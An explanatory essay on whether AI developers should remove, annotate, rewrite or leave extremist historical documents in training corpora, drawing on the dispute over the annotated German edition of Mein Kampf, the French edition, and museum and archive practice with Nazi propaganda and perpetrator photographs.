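# Removing, annotating or rewriting extremist historical documents in AI training data

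## Extremist historical documents in training data and four ways to treat them

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of text too large for anyone to read. Part of the corpus is usually old, and because developers gather text in bulk, some of the old part is racist, antisemitic or fascist. Examples include newspapers that mocked Black politicians, pamphlets that blamed Jews for shortages and lost wars, and the books and papers of fascist parties. A developer can remove these documents, keep them with notes, rewrite them, or leave them alone and control the finished model instead. Editors, museums and archives faced much the same decision for human readers long before language models existed.

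### From web page to assistant

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit collects automatically. It supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025).

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a typical process for cleaning raw web pages. The developers strip out menus and other boilerplate, block known malicious sites by address, and keep only documents that a classifier (a small model that gives each text a score or label) labels as English or Chinese with high confidence. A second classifier screens for sensitive content, and another program deletes near-duplicates. Any rule or classifier that decides what to exclude from the corpus is a filter. The developers trained the model on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces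 of words), so people could have checked only a tiny fraction of the filters' decisions by hand.

Then comes pretraining, the first and longest stage. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. For a document of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes down the sum

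−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

That sum does not depend on whether a sentence is true or decent, so a line from a pogrom leaflet counts as much as a line from an encyclopaedia. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner it began. Given the first half of a leaflet, it will tend to produce the second half.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with particular manners and limits. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both pretraining and post-training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In post-training, the models learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and software rewards the good ones. For the larger model,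 pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine. A developer who wants to remove, annotate or rewrite documents has to do so before the 47 days begin, and would have to repeat that training to reverse the decision. If the documents are left alone, the developer can work on the model's behaviour during post-training or later.

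### How the old text gets in

Extremist historical documents can enter training data through library scans of old print. Common Corpus, a project led by the Paris company Pleias, was the largest fully open training collection when its makers described it. It includes only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence, and contains just under two trillion tokens in 517 million documents (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, *Common Corpus*, 2025). English accounts for almost half, followed by French and German. Court records, patents, scientific papers and computer code make up much of the total, but the largest of the six collections, Open Culture, consists of 886 billion tokens of books and newspapers, with scans from the Library of Congress, the French national library, the Internet Archive and many others.

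Most of this material dates from the 18th and 19th centuries because of copyright, and for several national collections the team kept only titles from before 1884. But the American newspapers span 1690 to 1963, and the German ones span 1794 to 1957, which includes the whole Nazi period. For authors outside the United States, the team treats a work as being in the public domain 70 years after the author's death. By that rule, the writings of Nazi leaders who died in 1945 and 1946 have been in the public domain for about a decade.

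Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, measured how much of the old print is hateful. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 to score two million samples from 13 of the historical collections, in nine languages, from 0 to 3 in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. In any one category, between 0 and 3% of the texts in a collection received the top score. Violence scored highest, partly because the model reacted to almost any description of a violent event. In the other categories, generally fewer than 5% of texts scored above 0. The team then built a smaller set to train its own classifier, Celadon, and discarded harmless samples until they made up no more than half. Only 1.7% of this set had the top score for race and origin, so the rate across the full two million should be lower.

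Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) report a similar figure in *The German Commons* for a German corpus that grew out of Common Corpus. They ran Celadon over some 385,000 paragraphs and found that 1% scored 3 for race and origin, the highest score Celadon can give. But they took the scale to run up to 7, counted 3 as non-toxic, and concluded that the corpus holds only minimal amounts of harmful text. Even 1% is a lot of text in corpora this large. In Open Culture, it would be almost nine billion tokens, or about 90,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

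20th-century propaganda is more likely to enter training data through the web. The full texts of *Mein Kampf* and *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that claims to document a Jewish conspiracy, are easy to find online, where crawlers can copy them. According to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, Common Crawl deliberately keeps hateful pages because researchers who study hate speech want them. Altemir Marinas and colleagues report that Luccioni and Viviano sampled 1% of the archive's files for a 2021 study and found hate speech on 2 to 6% of pages. Filtering doesn't remove all such material. Gizmodo reports that when the Washington Post analysed C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the white-supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th among its sources. None of these figures separates historical propaganda from recent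 hate speech, so nobody can tell from them how much historical propaganda a web corpus contains.

### Three sorts of document that look alike

Propaganda is writing meant to make its readers hate or fear a group. It belongs to what historians call perpetrator documents, the texts of those who planned, carried out or promoted persecution. (The category is wider than propaganda. A railway timetable for deportations is a perpetrator document without one hateful word in it, and no filter for hatred would catch it.)

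Ordinary texts that incidentally carry the prejudice of their time are probably far more common. Arnett and colleagues print an adventure story written to entertain readers of an old American newspaper. In it, a character shouts racial abuse at an African man, and the narrator's own description is not much kinder.

Another category is testimony and scholarship about persecution, such as a survivor's memoir that repeats what the guards shouted, a trial transcript, or a historian's chapter that quotes a leaflet in full. These texts have the opposite purpose to propaganda but share its vocabulary, so a crude filter deletes them first. The C4 dataset, for instance, excludes every document that contained any word from a public list of obscenities, regardless of how the word was used.

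The 0-to-3 scale was an attempt to do better. A text that mentions stereotypes or violence objectively gets 0. One that implies a prejudice gets 1, and one that states it clearly, without aggression or campaigning, gets 2. Texts get 3 if they promote hatred or the superiority of a group, call for violence, or argue persuasively for a stereotype. The annotators disregarded slurs as such, so that single words would not decide the score. Testimony should therefore get 0, everyday prejudice 1 or 2, and propaganda 3, but even human annotators don't always separate these categories cleanly. The adventure story got a 2 for race, while a political gossip column from about 1889 that scoffed at a Black candidate's hopes of taking his seat in Congress got a 3, the same score as a call for a pogrom.

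### One extract, four treatments

Suppose that a provincial newspaper printed this in 1923 (the extract is invented):

This invented example of an extremist historical pamphlet combines a report of a food shortage with a false accusation against Jews and a call to expel them: "The harvest has failed in three districts, and bread costs twice what it did at Easter. Every honest man knows that the Jewish dealers have hidden the grain, and we shall not eat until we drive them out."

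**Remove.** The developer deletes the article, so the model doesn't train on the accusation. Filters usually work on whole documents, so the model also loses the price of bread. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the team behind Apertus, an open Swiss model, filtered web text this way. They trained classifiers mostly on the labels from Pleias's historical samples and dropped the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. A fixed share is imprecise because it removes 5% of the documents in a language regardless of how many are hateful.

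**Annotate.** Both sentences stay as printed, and the developer adds a note. What the note contains, and where it stands, varies a good deal.

**Rewrite.** A new version replaces the original, for example: "The harvest has failed in three districts, and bread costs twice what it did at Easter. Many people in the town are angry with the grain dealers and want the council to act." This version keeps the first sentence but removes the incitement and any sign that a newspaper had printed it. Arnett and colleagues instruct a model to rewrite documents this way while keeping the original style, tone and wording as far as possible. If a passage contains only hatred, the model turns it into an argument against the prejudice.

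**Leave unaltered.** The extract goes into the corpus as it stands, and any protection comes later, from post-training or from checks on what the model writes. Builders of historical language models have a particular reason to choose this, because they train only on text from before a chosen date so that their models write as people did then. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. They reproduce the prejudice of their sources, which the author addresses in the models' terms of use. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an English corpus for 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from digitised library books, and cleaning aimed at scanning errors. Both corpora end too early to contain fascist writing, so their prejudice is of the older, everyday kind.

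Developers can also combine treatments. Pleias adds warnings to milder passages and rewrites the worst. *Detoxifying the Commons*, the company's own summary, puts the rewritten share at about 1% of the data. The cutoff is odd because the team adds up the five scores and considers rewriting only passages that total 7 or more. A passage with a 3 for racial hatred and 0 for everything else therefore counts as mildly toxic and gets a warning.

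### Kinds of note

The word "annotation" covers four quite different things. Applied to the invented extract, they might look like this:

| Kind of note | Where it stands | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Content warning | Before the document | This article blames Jewish traders for a food shortage and calls for their expulsion. The charge is an old antisemitic one and has led to real attacks. |
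| Tag | Before or after the passage | Unsafe: hatred |
| Reflection | In the text, after the passage | The writer goes from a price that anyone could check to a charge with no evidence. I would not repeat it as fact. |
| Scholarly note | At the words "have hidden the grain" | Police searched the dealers' stores that August and found them empty. The crop failed after a wet summer. |

A content warning explains why the document is harmful. Arnett and colleagues have a model write the warning in the document's original language and give cultural, ethical, legal or moral reasons. The model may also state that the text is harmless. A tag gives a verdict without reasons. A reflection is a comment in which the future assistant judges the preceding text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model guided by a charter of values writes reflections in both the first and the third person. One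 of its instructions is to work out whether the passage endorses harm or merely depicts it, which distinguishes propaganda from testimony.

Papers don't use these names consistently. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses "safety reflection" for a label that a small classifier adds after each segment of text. The label is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. It includes no reasoning, so it is a tag by the definitions here.

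Unlike the other three, a scholarly note requires knowledge from outside the document; someone has to have looked up the police search. The annotated German edition of *Mein Kampf* consists largely of such notes, which are slow and expensive to produce. They are also easy to lose. When Gienapp and colleagues converted sources with structural markup into plain text, they systematically cut footnotes, references and editorial apparatus to keep only the core text. The same process would remove the notes from a critical edition of a Nazi tract and keep the tract itself.

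### Where the positions part

No published study seems to have compared all four treatments on extremist historical documents. The dispute depends on three questions that researchers have studied separately, mostly with web text or invented facts.

Every treatment except leaving the corpus alone requires identifying the extremist documents reliably. It is unclear whether anyone can do this, since existing tools give conflicting results even on plain modern cases. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares filters for training data with guardrails, the programs that check a finished model's inputs and outputs. The filters passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets that two of the guardrails labelled unsafe and a third labelled controversial. People who judged such sentences saw harm in both keeping and deleting them, and one objected that a deletion would leave the model without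 "some political points of view".

In pretraining, a model is still trained to predict the tokens of a hateful passage when a note accompanies it, whereas a human reader can believe a historian's note over the propaganda. A warning placed before the passage becomes part of the context from which the model predicts it, so the model may come to associate that kind of language with that kind of warning. A tag or reflection placed afterwards can't have this effect, because it isn't in the context when the model predicts the passage. It can teach the model what to write after a hateful passage, which may or may not affect how readily the model produces one. Pleias released its warnings and rewrites before showing that they work, and left the evidence to future research.

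The case for deletion depends on whether exposure does harm. Langlais and colleagues expect a model trained on untreated old texts to reproduce their language and spread it further. But the same company's warnings are meant to produce a model that can reason about harmful ideas, which it can hardly do with an accusation that was missing from its training data. If exposure mainly leads a model to express hatred, deletion is the obvious remedy, even though some history is lost. If exposure mainly helps a model recognise hatred, deletion could leave an assistant that mistakes the story of the hidden grain for an ordinary complaint about food prices.

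## The annotated edition of Mein Kampf and the dispute over it

Adolf Hitler wrote *Mein Kampf* between 1924 and 1926, partly in prison after a failed coup. The book mixes autobiography, party history and a political programme, with hatred of Jews throughout, and its publisher had distributed about 12 million copies by 1945. For seventy years after the war, nobody in Germany could legally reprint it, though anyone who wanted a copy could get one. When that restriction ended, historians in Munich published the whole text with thousands of scholarly notes. Some critics thought the edition had too many notes, some thought it had too few, and others thought it should not have been published.

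### A ban by copyright

After the war the American occupiers transferred the assets of the Nazi Party's publisher, including the copyright in *Mein Kampf*, to the state of Bavaria, which used the copyright to stop new German editions. Gregor, Wirsching and colleagues (2015) stress in *Hitlers „Mein Kampf“* that the book itself was never banned. Germans could own it, trade old copies and read it in libraries. The Bayerische Landeszentrale für politische Bildungsarbeit, Bavaria's agency for civic education, points out that, paradoxically, historians couldn't publish the text even with a scholarly commentary, while the bare text was easy to find online.

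German copyright ends 70 years after the author's death, so Bavaria's control of *Mein Kampf* expired at the end of 2015. The Institute for Contemporary History in Munich, which had already edited Hitler's speeches and Joseph Goebbels's diaries, had long wanted to publish a critical edition, but Bavaria had refused permission. In 2012 the state government promised half a million euros for the edition, but two years later it reversed its decision. The historian Wolfgang Benz tells the story in one of the thirteen texts on the dispute that Gestrich and Schaich (2017) collected in *Hitler, Mein Kampf*. Charlotte Knobloch, the leader of Munich's Jewish community, persuaded the state premier to reconsider while he was on a trip to Israel. His cabinet then resolved that the book caused the victims of Nazism and their relatives great pain.

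The Institute for Contemporary History went ahead without the grant. In a pre-publication announcement, *Hitler, Mein Kampf. A critical edition*, it wrote that historians still lacked a scholarly edition of Hitler's longest work. It added that the public would find the text anyway, in second-hand shops or online, and that it wanted to offer a "counter-text". The institute published the edition itself in January 2016, at 59 euros, partly to keep commercial publishers from exploiting it.

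### What German law still forbids

Once the copyright lapsed, only criminal law could prevent a reprint. Section 86 of the German Criminal Code prohibits spreading the propaganda of banned organisations, including Nazi ones. But the Federal Court of Justice held in 1979 that it doesn't cover *Mein Kampf*, because the book predates the democratic constitution that the section protects. Section 130, on *Volksverhetzung* (incitement to hatred), could still apply. Under it, anyone who distributes material that incites hatred against a national, racial or religious group risks up to three years in prison. Both sections exempt distribution for civic education, art, research, teaching or reporting on history.

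In practice, a publisher may sell Hitler's text with a scholarly commentary but may face prosecution for selling it without one. In *Mein Kampf*, a lecture on the edition he co-edited, Plöckinger (2019) recounts that about six months after the edition came out, Der Schelm, a far-right publisher in Leipzig, tried to publish the book without notes. The state prosecuted those responsible, and they were convicted and punished. The historian Neil Gregor argues in Gestrich and Schaich's collection that the annotated edition makes such cases easier to win, because a far-right publisher can no longer plausibly claim to be reprinting the book for study.

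Jeremy Adler, a literary scholar in London, thought the annotated edition should count as illegal too. He allowed that professional historians might claim special reasons, but this edition was meant to enlighten the general public. That objection is weak, since the exemption names civic education alongside research. Nobody has settled how much commentary a publisher needs. An unannotated text with a page of warnings at the front would be harder to judge than either the Munich edition or Der Schelm's.

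### How the notes sit on the page

Hitler's text appears only on the right-hand pages, in slightly heavier type. The editors placed their notes on the facing page and around the text, and recorded changes between printings in the outer margin. The edition has more than 3,500 notes in nearly 2,000 pages. Plöckinger says the team rejected ordinary footnotes because these would have made the commentary look subordinate to Hitler's text. The team wanted two versions of events, side by side and on the same level.

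The marginal notes on wording mostly cover minor differences, such as the switching between "Russia" and "Soviet Union" in printings from around the time of Hitler's pact with Stalin. Other notes identify people. Few readers today would know that the "master saddler" is Friedrich Ebert, the first president of the Weimar Republic. Many notes correct Hitler's account of his own life. He dates his move from Vienna to Munich a year too early, and the editors show that he stayed in Vienna until after his 24th birthday, when he received his father's inheritance.

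A large share of the notes trace where Hitler's ideas came from. In a review titled *Mein Kampf*, the historian Umbach (2016) gives the example of Hitler's political awakening, which Hitler presents as a conflict with his father. The editors found the model for it in Richard Wagner's autobiographical writings. The notes also cover later events, which is unusual in an edition. Where Hitler demands that the state stop disabled people from having children, the editors refer the reader to the Nazi sterilisation law of 1933.

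Some notes correct misreadings caused by hindsight. Modern Germans associate *Rassenschande*, "racial defilement", with the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and other Germans. Plöckinger explains that Hitler's first readers would have thought of relations between white women and the black soldiers France had stationed in the Rhineland. A classifier that looks for hateful words would rightly flag the term in either sense, but it wouldn't identify which group Hitler meant.

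The editors disagreed about how much to guide the reader. Plöckinger didn't want to lead people through every sentence, and the team dropped a plan for long chapter introductions and wrote one general introduction of about 90 pages instead. He contrasts this with a recent Dutch edition that has almost no annotations.

Andreas Wirsching, the institute's director, promised that nobody would be able to read a page of Hitler without noticing the commentary. That promise seems somewhat overstated, since the historian Wolfgang Schieder counted at least fifty left-hand pages with three notes or fewer and at least ten that are empty. He adds that because the editors kept the original page layout, an admirer can read down the right-hand side and enjoy *Mein Kampf* as if it were an old copy.

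### The poison gas passage

Near the end of the book, Hitler writes about Germany's defeat in the First World War. He claims that the sacrifice of millions would not have been in vain if twelve or fifteen thousand Jews had been put under poison gas at the start of the war and during it, as German soldiers were at the front. People often cite this sentence as an announcement of the Holocaust.

In his review, Benz goes through the editors' note on this passage. The editors give further examples of violent anti-Jewish rhetoric and report how Heinrich Himmler, later the head of the SS, reacted to the sentence. They then correct the popular reading by explaining that there was no plan to exterminate the Jews in the mid-1920s, and that the regime aimed to exclude and expel them in its first years in power. Genocide became the aim only gradually, once Germany had occupied Poland, and more firmly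 after it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The note ends with the stages of the murder and the number of victims. In their introduction, the editors add that the sentence was not a call to kill millions, but that it did include the possibility of mass murder.

A content warning could truthfully have stated that in this passage Hitler imagines the killing of Jews. Readers would then have understood the horror of the passage, but they would probably also have made the historical mistake. The scholarly note corrects that mistake without hiding the horror, but it depends on decades of research into when the Nazi leadership made each decision.

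The note is hard to find through the index. When Benz looked up "poison gas", the entry referred him to "World War, First" and then to "chemical weapons", which listed three passages, none of them the right one. The entries for "Antisemitism" and "Racial Antisemitism" referred him to each other. He finally found the passage under "Jews", in the sub-entry "poison gas".

### Notes that may help the wrong side

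Moshe Zimmermann, an Israeli historian, begins his review with a story about Helmut von Gerlach, a German politician who was an antisemite in his youth. Gerlach recalled reading a pamphlet from an association that fought antisemitism and concluding that the antisemites were right. Zimmermann fears that the notes in the Munich edition could have the same effect, and he uses the chapter on "Nation and Race" to show how.

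Hitler claims in Mein Kampf that Jews pose as a religious community to hide that they are a people. The editors respond in a note that some Jews rejected the religious definition and that certain Jewish doctors even spoke of a race. They mention only at the end that most Jews did see themselves as a religious community. Zimmermann accepts that each statement is accurate, but argues that a reader who knows little will conclude that the Jews themselves agreed with Hitler. He makes the same complaint about a scholarly note on whether Jews smelled of garlic, because answering such a claim at all treats it as worth discussing.

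In a second review a year after publication, Adler also attacks gaps in the commentary. He writes that one note that seems to define Jewishness consists of 44 lines of antisemitic quotations with no disavowal, and that slanders elsewhere have no comment at all. He thinks readers will take the lack of comment as agreement.

Alan Steinweis, a Holocaust historian who sits on the institute's advisory board and had written a memorandum for the project, replied to him. Steinweis argues that the editors challenge a great many of Hitler's factual claims, but that nobody can refute a bare expression of hatred, such as calling a people children of the devil. He adds that readers of two huge scholarly volumes can recognise bigotry without help. This answers some of Adler's examples well but doesn't cover all the gaps. Zimmermann points out that there is no note on Hitler's claim that Jews had brought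 the black soldiers to the Rhineland, which is factually false because France sent them.

German historians had different complaints. Götz Aly calls hundreds of the notes unproductive. When Hitler writes that there were very few Jews in Linz, the editors supply the exact figure of 587 with three references, which only confirms his claim. Yet Aly says they don't comment on Hitler's promise that the lower classes would rise, a promise that helps explain why people voted for him. Schieder objects to the editors' search for Hitler's sources. They repeatedly describe a passage as "reminiscent" of an earlier book without evidence that Hitler had read it, and in one case the supposed influence is a fourth-century Syrian religious teacher.

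Plöckinger concedes part of this. He says experts told the team that it had explained too much, such as that white and blue are the colours of Bavaria, while others said it had explained too little. When asked whom the edition was for, the editors "never found an answer". Christian Hartmann, who led the team, sounds more confident in the Goethe-Institut interview *Much was already mapped out*, where he describes it as an edition for everyone. Most of the criticism seems to come from that ambition, since beginners, unlike specialists, cannot supply missing rebuttals or skip redundant ones.

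### Whether there should have been an edition at all

Jewish organisations disagreed about the edition. Umbach reports that Germany's central Jewish council welcomed it as a teaching tool, while the World Jewish Congress had concerns. Knobloch, a former president of the council, warned that legal distribution of the book would open a Pandora's box. In their introduction, the editors called this fear "psychologically comprehensible" but asked whether it overestimated a stale and largely incomprehensible book. Hartmann responds more respectfully in the Goethe-Institut interview. He says that survivors who never want to see the book again deserve a serious hearing, but that copies and translations exist all over the world, and that without a critical edition the market might have filled with reprints sympathetic to Hitler.

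In *An Unnecessary Undertaking?*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* journalist Bahners (2017) finds the editors' answer to Knobloch condescending, because she had consulted other survivors and was speaking for them. He thinks it reflects an old habit of the institute. In the 1980s its director contrasted German research with the "mythical" memory of Jewish survivors, and in 1965 the institute rejected a manuscript by the Auschwitz survivor H. G. Adler, Jeremy Adler's father, as too personal.

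Bahners mainly criticizes the claim that the edition was necessary. In his foreword, Wirsching calls it "undisputed" that leaving the book without a commentary would be irresponsible. Bahners replies that plenty of people had disputed the need for an edition, including Benz, who had worked at the institute for two decades. Bahners also finds the editors' position contradictory, because they treat the book as too dangerous to publish without commentary yet expect notes to make it harmless at once.

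Before publication, Wirsching argued that readers need a commentary because even sceptical ones can't check Hitler's claims themselves. He examined a 1914 letter in which Hitler described his poverty in Vienna, a story that *Mein Kampf* repeats, and found four of the letter's six statements demonstrably false. Readers could not discover by good sense alone that Hitler had drawn an orphan's benefit and asked his aunt for money. This is a strong argument for annotating factual claims, but a weaker one for annotating the abuse and the calls for violence, which readers can judge without archival evidence.

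Jeremy Adler rejected the project in principle, in an article published the day before the book appeared. He argued that scholarly editions exist to preserve a text and serve its author's intentions, so an edition meant to defeat its author is a contradiction, and that "absolute evil cannot be edited". He also took offence at the page design, which follows printed editions of the Hebrew Bible and the Talmud. Wirsching answered that Adler was restoring the myth of a forbidden book. The historian Ian Kershaw pointed out that scholars edit the works of dictators all the time. Adler at one point accused Plöckinger's team of antisemitism. Plöckinger disagrees with Adler on many points but still recommends his essays as companion reading.

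Umbach asks whether framing can "decontaminate" the text. Raphael Gross, then director of a Jewish history institute in Leipzig, worried that the monumental format unintentionally repeated the pathos of Hitler's own rhetoric. The editors had intended the layout to put Hitler in his place. Umbach largely defends them, but on other grounds. She argues that anyone looking for words to inspire neo-Nazis would do better with Goebbels's speeches, and that the notes are valuable because they show how ordinary many of Hitler's ideas were in his time. On that view, the notes are meant to explain why respectable people found the book persuasive. This is a more modest goal than making the book harmless, and the edition seems to meet it.

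### The readers

There were some 15,000 advance orders for the first printing of 4,000 copies, which sold out at once. By January 2017 the institute had sold 85,000 copies and was preparing a sixth printing (Mund, *Critical edition of "Mein Kampf" set for sixth printing*, 2017). The institute told the press that, according to its data, the buyers were teachers and people interested in history, not "right-wing radicals" (DW, *Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' becomes best-seller in Germany*, 2017). It also said that Knobloch's fears had not come true so far. Nobody had filed a criminal complaint against the edition, the far right had not used it in a propaganda campaign, and no right-wing publisher had put out a rival version immediately after the copyright expired.

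No study seems to have measured what readers of the edition came to believe, and sales figures can't show it. Zimmermann suspects that some people bought the edition for a glimpse of forbidden secrets. The best evidence that anyone read it closely is Hartmann's remark that people wrote to him about small errors. The lack of a far-right revival around the edition is also weak evidence that the notes worked, because the people who most needed them were unlikely to see them. Benz doubts that extremists would buy an edition with critical commentary, and says *Mein Kampf* plays only a minor part in their scene. Gestrich and Schaich note that there is very little research on how the far right reads the book today.

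A developer who annotates a corpus has more control than a publisher, since the developer decides which copy the model is trained on. But if the corpus also includes web pages, it may well contain the unannotated text too.

The institute later put the whole annotated edition online, free and searchable. In The Forward's *German scholars make their best-selling annotated version of Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' available*, Wirsching explains that the internet was already full of versions from dubious sources. Plöckinger says the editors had discussed an online version for years because they wanted to make it nearly impossible to extract Hitler's text without the annotations. The plain-text conversion that Gienapp and colleagues used extracts the text without them.

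### The French edition of 2021

The French publisher Fayard published its own critical edition in June 2021 under the title *Historiciser le mal* ("Historicising Evil"). About a dozen researchers worked on it, according to Mémoire d'Auschwitz's *Historiciser le mal* (2022). Fayard's *Avertissement aux lecteurs* (notice to readers) mentions a formal partnership with the Munich institute. The French team took the opposite approach to guiding readers. Plöckinger, who knew the project before it appeared, describes introductions of about twenty pages that summarise and analyse each chapter, followed by twenty to forty pages of Hitler's text. Zimmermann had recommended something similar for the German edition, a short essay at the start of each chapter instead of hair-splitting notes. The French edition also has notes, so readers get the rebuttal both before the text and beside it.

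A first French version of *Mein Kampf* appeared in 1934. For the new one, the translator Olivier Mannoni had to decide whether to keep the flaws in Hitler's prose, a problem the Munich team didn't have. He says in DW's *New French version of Hitler's Mein Kampf hits bookstores* that translators once had to write good French and smooth over a text's roughness. He and the historians instead revised his draft line by line to make it less literary and keep the original's defects, as the historian Florent Brayard explains in CNRS Le Journal's *Mein Kampf reste une source irremplaçable pour la compréhension du nazisme*. Their reasoning applies to any rewriting of an extremist text, because a version that reads better than the original also makes its author look like a clearer thinker than he was.

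Fayard deliberately made the book hard to buy. It cost 100 euros, and History News Network reports that bookshops could supply it only by special order and that all proceeds went to the Auschwitz-Birkenau Foundation. According to Modern Ghana, which likens the approach to cigarette packaging, the cover was plain white and shops were not allowed to display the book. Fayard gave 1,000 of the first 10,000 copies to libraries that asked for one.

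These terms responded to a dispute in France. The historian Annette Wieviorka had feared that shops would display *Mein Kampf* prominently, while a group of other historians had called for a free digital edition. *La barbarie deconstruite* (2022), an article from the French human rights league (LDH), treats both concerns as settled. Wieviorka's probably is, but the book runs to some 900 pages, costs 100 euros and has to be ordered, which is nearly the opposite of a free digital edition. Brayard was still describing an online version as a plan for later.

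## How Holocaust museums and archives present perpetrators' documents

The Munich historians had years to annotate one book. A museum curator has to frame a poster in a few lines, and an archivist may look after millions of papers that nobody will describe individually. The methods curators and archivists use would be more practical for a developer to apply to a training corpus, although they were designed for human readers.

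### A poster on a museum wall

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington created an exhibition on Nazi propaganda that later travelled to Brussels, the United Nations and other American museums. According to the museum's *State of Deception* page, the exhibition challenges visitors to question and analyse what they see.

Steven Luckert, the curator of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's exhibition on Nazi propaganda, included images that aren't overtly hateful. In its announcement, the museum explains that the Nazis had to appeal to far more people than a fanatical minority. Luckert adds that Hitler borrowed methods from Allied war propaganda, from his socialist and communist rivals, and from advertising. One of the first things visitors see is a 1932 campaign poster showing only Hitler's face and surname, which a filter for hateful words would not flag. The poster hangs at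 the end of a darkened corridor, and *Nazis' 'Terrible Weapon,' Aimed at Minds and Hearts*, a review in History News Network, calls it perhaps the most haunting image in the show. If anything, the display makes the poster more powerful.

The poster is displayed near *Der Anti-Nazi*, a booklet that a German Jewish umbrella group published the same year to refute Nazi claims. Luckert told JTA, a Jewish news agency, that the booklet's arguments were unassailable and that it had no effect. Since many of the Munich notes do roughly what the booklet did, its failure gives some reason to doubt that rebuttals work. But the booklet had to compete with a huge propaganda machine, while a museum visitor sees both sides in the same room.

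Captions supply much of the context for openly antisemitic objects. Southern Jewish Life's *National World War II Museum hosting USHMM exhibit on Nazi propaganda* prints a caption for Bruno Hanisch's poster "Behind the Enemy Powers: the Jew", from about 1942. According to the caption, Nazi propagandists often showed "the Jew" as a conspirator behind the scenes in countries at war with Germany, and the poster's figure is a caricature of a "Jewish financier" who manipulates Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union.

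The caption combines a content warning with a scholarly note but offers no evidence against the conspiracy theory. This avoids the problem Moshe Zimmermann saw in the Munich edition, that answering an absurd claim made it look debatable. But the caption would probably do little to dissuade a visitor who already half believes the theory.

The exhibition also includes the people the propaganda attacked. The Bullock Museum in Texas hosted the exhibition, and its *State of Deception* page describes first-person interviews about the propaganda's consequences alongside the artefacts and film footage. Even so, The Forward's *Why Nazi Propaganda Is Not As Relevant As You Might Think* found that the exhibition had limited lessons for the present.

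Curators can also frame an object without words. Blumenthal (2024) reports in *One Hope From Changes at This Holocaust Museum* that students at a Holocaust museum outside Detroit used to take selfies with a Nazi officer's uniform. The museum kept the uniform on display but partly blocked the view with photographs of German soldiers.

### The dispute over perpetrators' photographs

Perpetrators took many of the photographs of the Holocaust. SS men made the "Auschwitz album", which shows the selection of Hungarian Jews at Birkenau in 1944. At Liepāja in Latvia, an SS man photographed women in their underwear moments before their execution. Radonić (2023), in *Displaying Violence in Memorial Museums*, notes that survivors remember the clicking of cameras as part of the torture.

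In 2008 the historian Susan Crane proposed "choosing not to look". Radonić summarises her argument that atrocity photographs have reached the limits of their usefulness, even for scholars, because nobody can look at them without reviving the "cultural codes of genocide and racism" in them. The writer Janina Struk also objects to displaying such photographs, on behalf of the victims they show. A picture from the Auschwitz album, of an elderly woman and children, has stood beside a path at Birkenau since 1999. Struk points out that they had no choice about being photographed or about being seen now.

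Struk's objection applies less to a pamphlet, which usually shows no identifiable victim. Crane's objection readily applies, because it concerns the material's effect on even critical readers. Developers who delete propaganda from a corpus have much the same worry about its effect on models.

Crane herself seems to allow for exceptions. *The Special Case of Four Auschwitz Photographs* (Crane, 2008) reviews art historian Georges Didi-Huberman's book about four pictures that Jewish prisoners took secretly at Auschwitz in 1944. The SS had forced these prisoners to burn the bodies from the gas chambers, and the resistance smuggled the film out. Didi-Huberman argues that people must look at the pictures, and Crane is largely sympathetic. She suggests treating them as an exception that could lead to new rules.

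A rule based on who took a photograph requires knowing the photographer's identity. Lower's *To Catch a Killer* describes a photograph of Germans and local collaborators shooting a woman and a boy at the edge of a ravine. Lower first thought it could convict the killers, many of whom had lied under oath and escaped punishment. The photographer turned out to be a Slovak soldier, Lubomir Skrovina. According to a review published by Claremont McKenna College, his German superiors knew he was taking the picture, but he smuggled atrocity pictures home for possible use by anti-Nazi forces. Anyone who had set the photograph aside as a killer's trophy would have mistaken its origin and lost evidence of murder.

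In *Images from the Holocaust*, Bothe, Kreutzmüller and colleagues argue for showing photographs of Nazi deportations with notes. Their project, #LastSeen, collects these photographs in an online atlas. One, from the Bavarian town of Weiden, shows four people with light luggage outside a station. It could be a family farewell, except for the stars on their clothes. Markers on the picture open notes that identify Willy and Rosa Hausmann and their children Hermann and Wilhelm, whom the Nazis deported in April 1942 and then murdered. A local man took the photograph for the town's war chronicle. The notes make the picture more disturbing because the violence in it is almost invisible without them.

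Jonathan Matthews, head of the photo archives at the Israeli memorial Yad Vashem, describes a harder case in the same publication. Religious groups and, more recently, women's organisations have asked the museum to remove two photographs of undressed women, one of them from Liepāja. Supporters of the display replied that evidence of Nazi crimes in the former Soviet Union is scarce. Matthews doubts that either side can speak for the women. The archive rarely withholds anything, but it kept off its website some exceptionally gruesome images of body parts and an album showing soldiers raping and murdering a woman.

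Victims' families also disagree about perpetrators' photographs. Radonić mentions a researcher who stopped using a photograph of two bodies at Mauthausen after a relative of one of the men asked him to. But Lili Jakob, the survivor who found the Auschwitz album, recognised her family in it and called it the only possession she had left.

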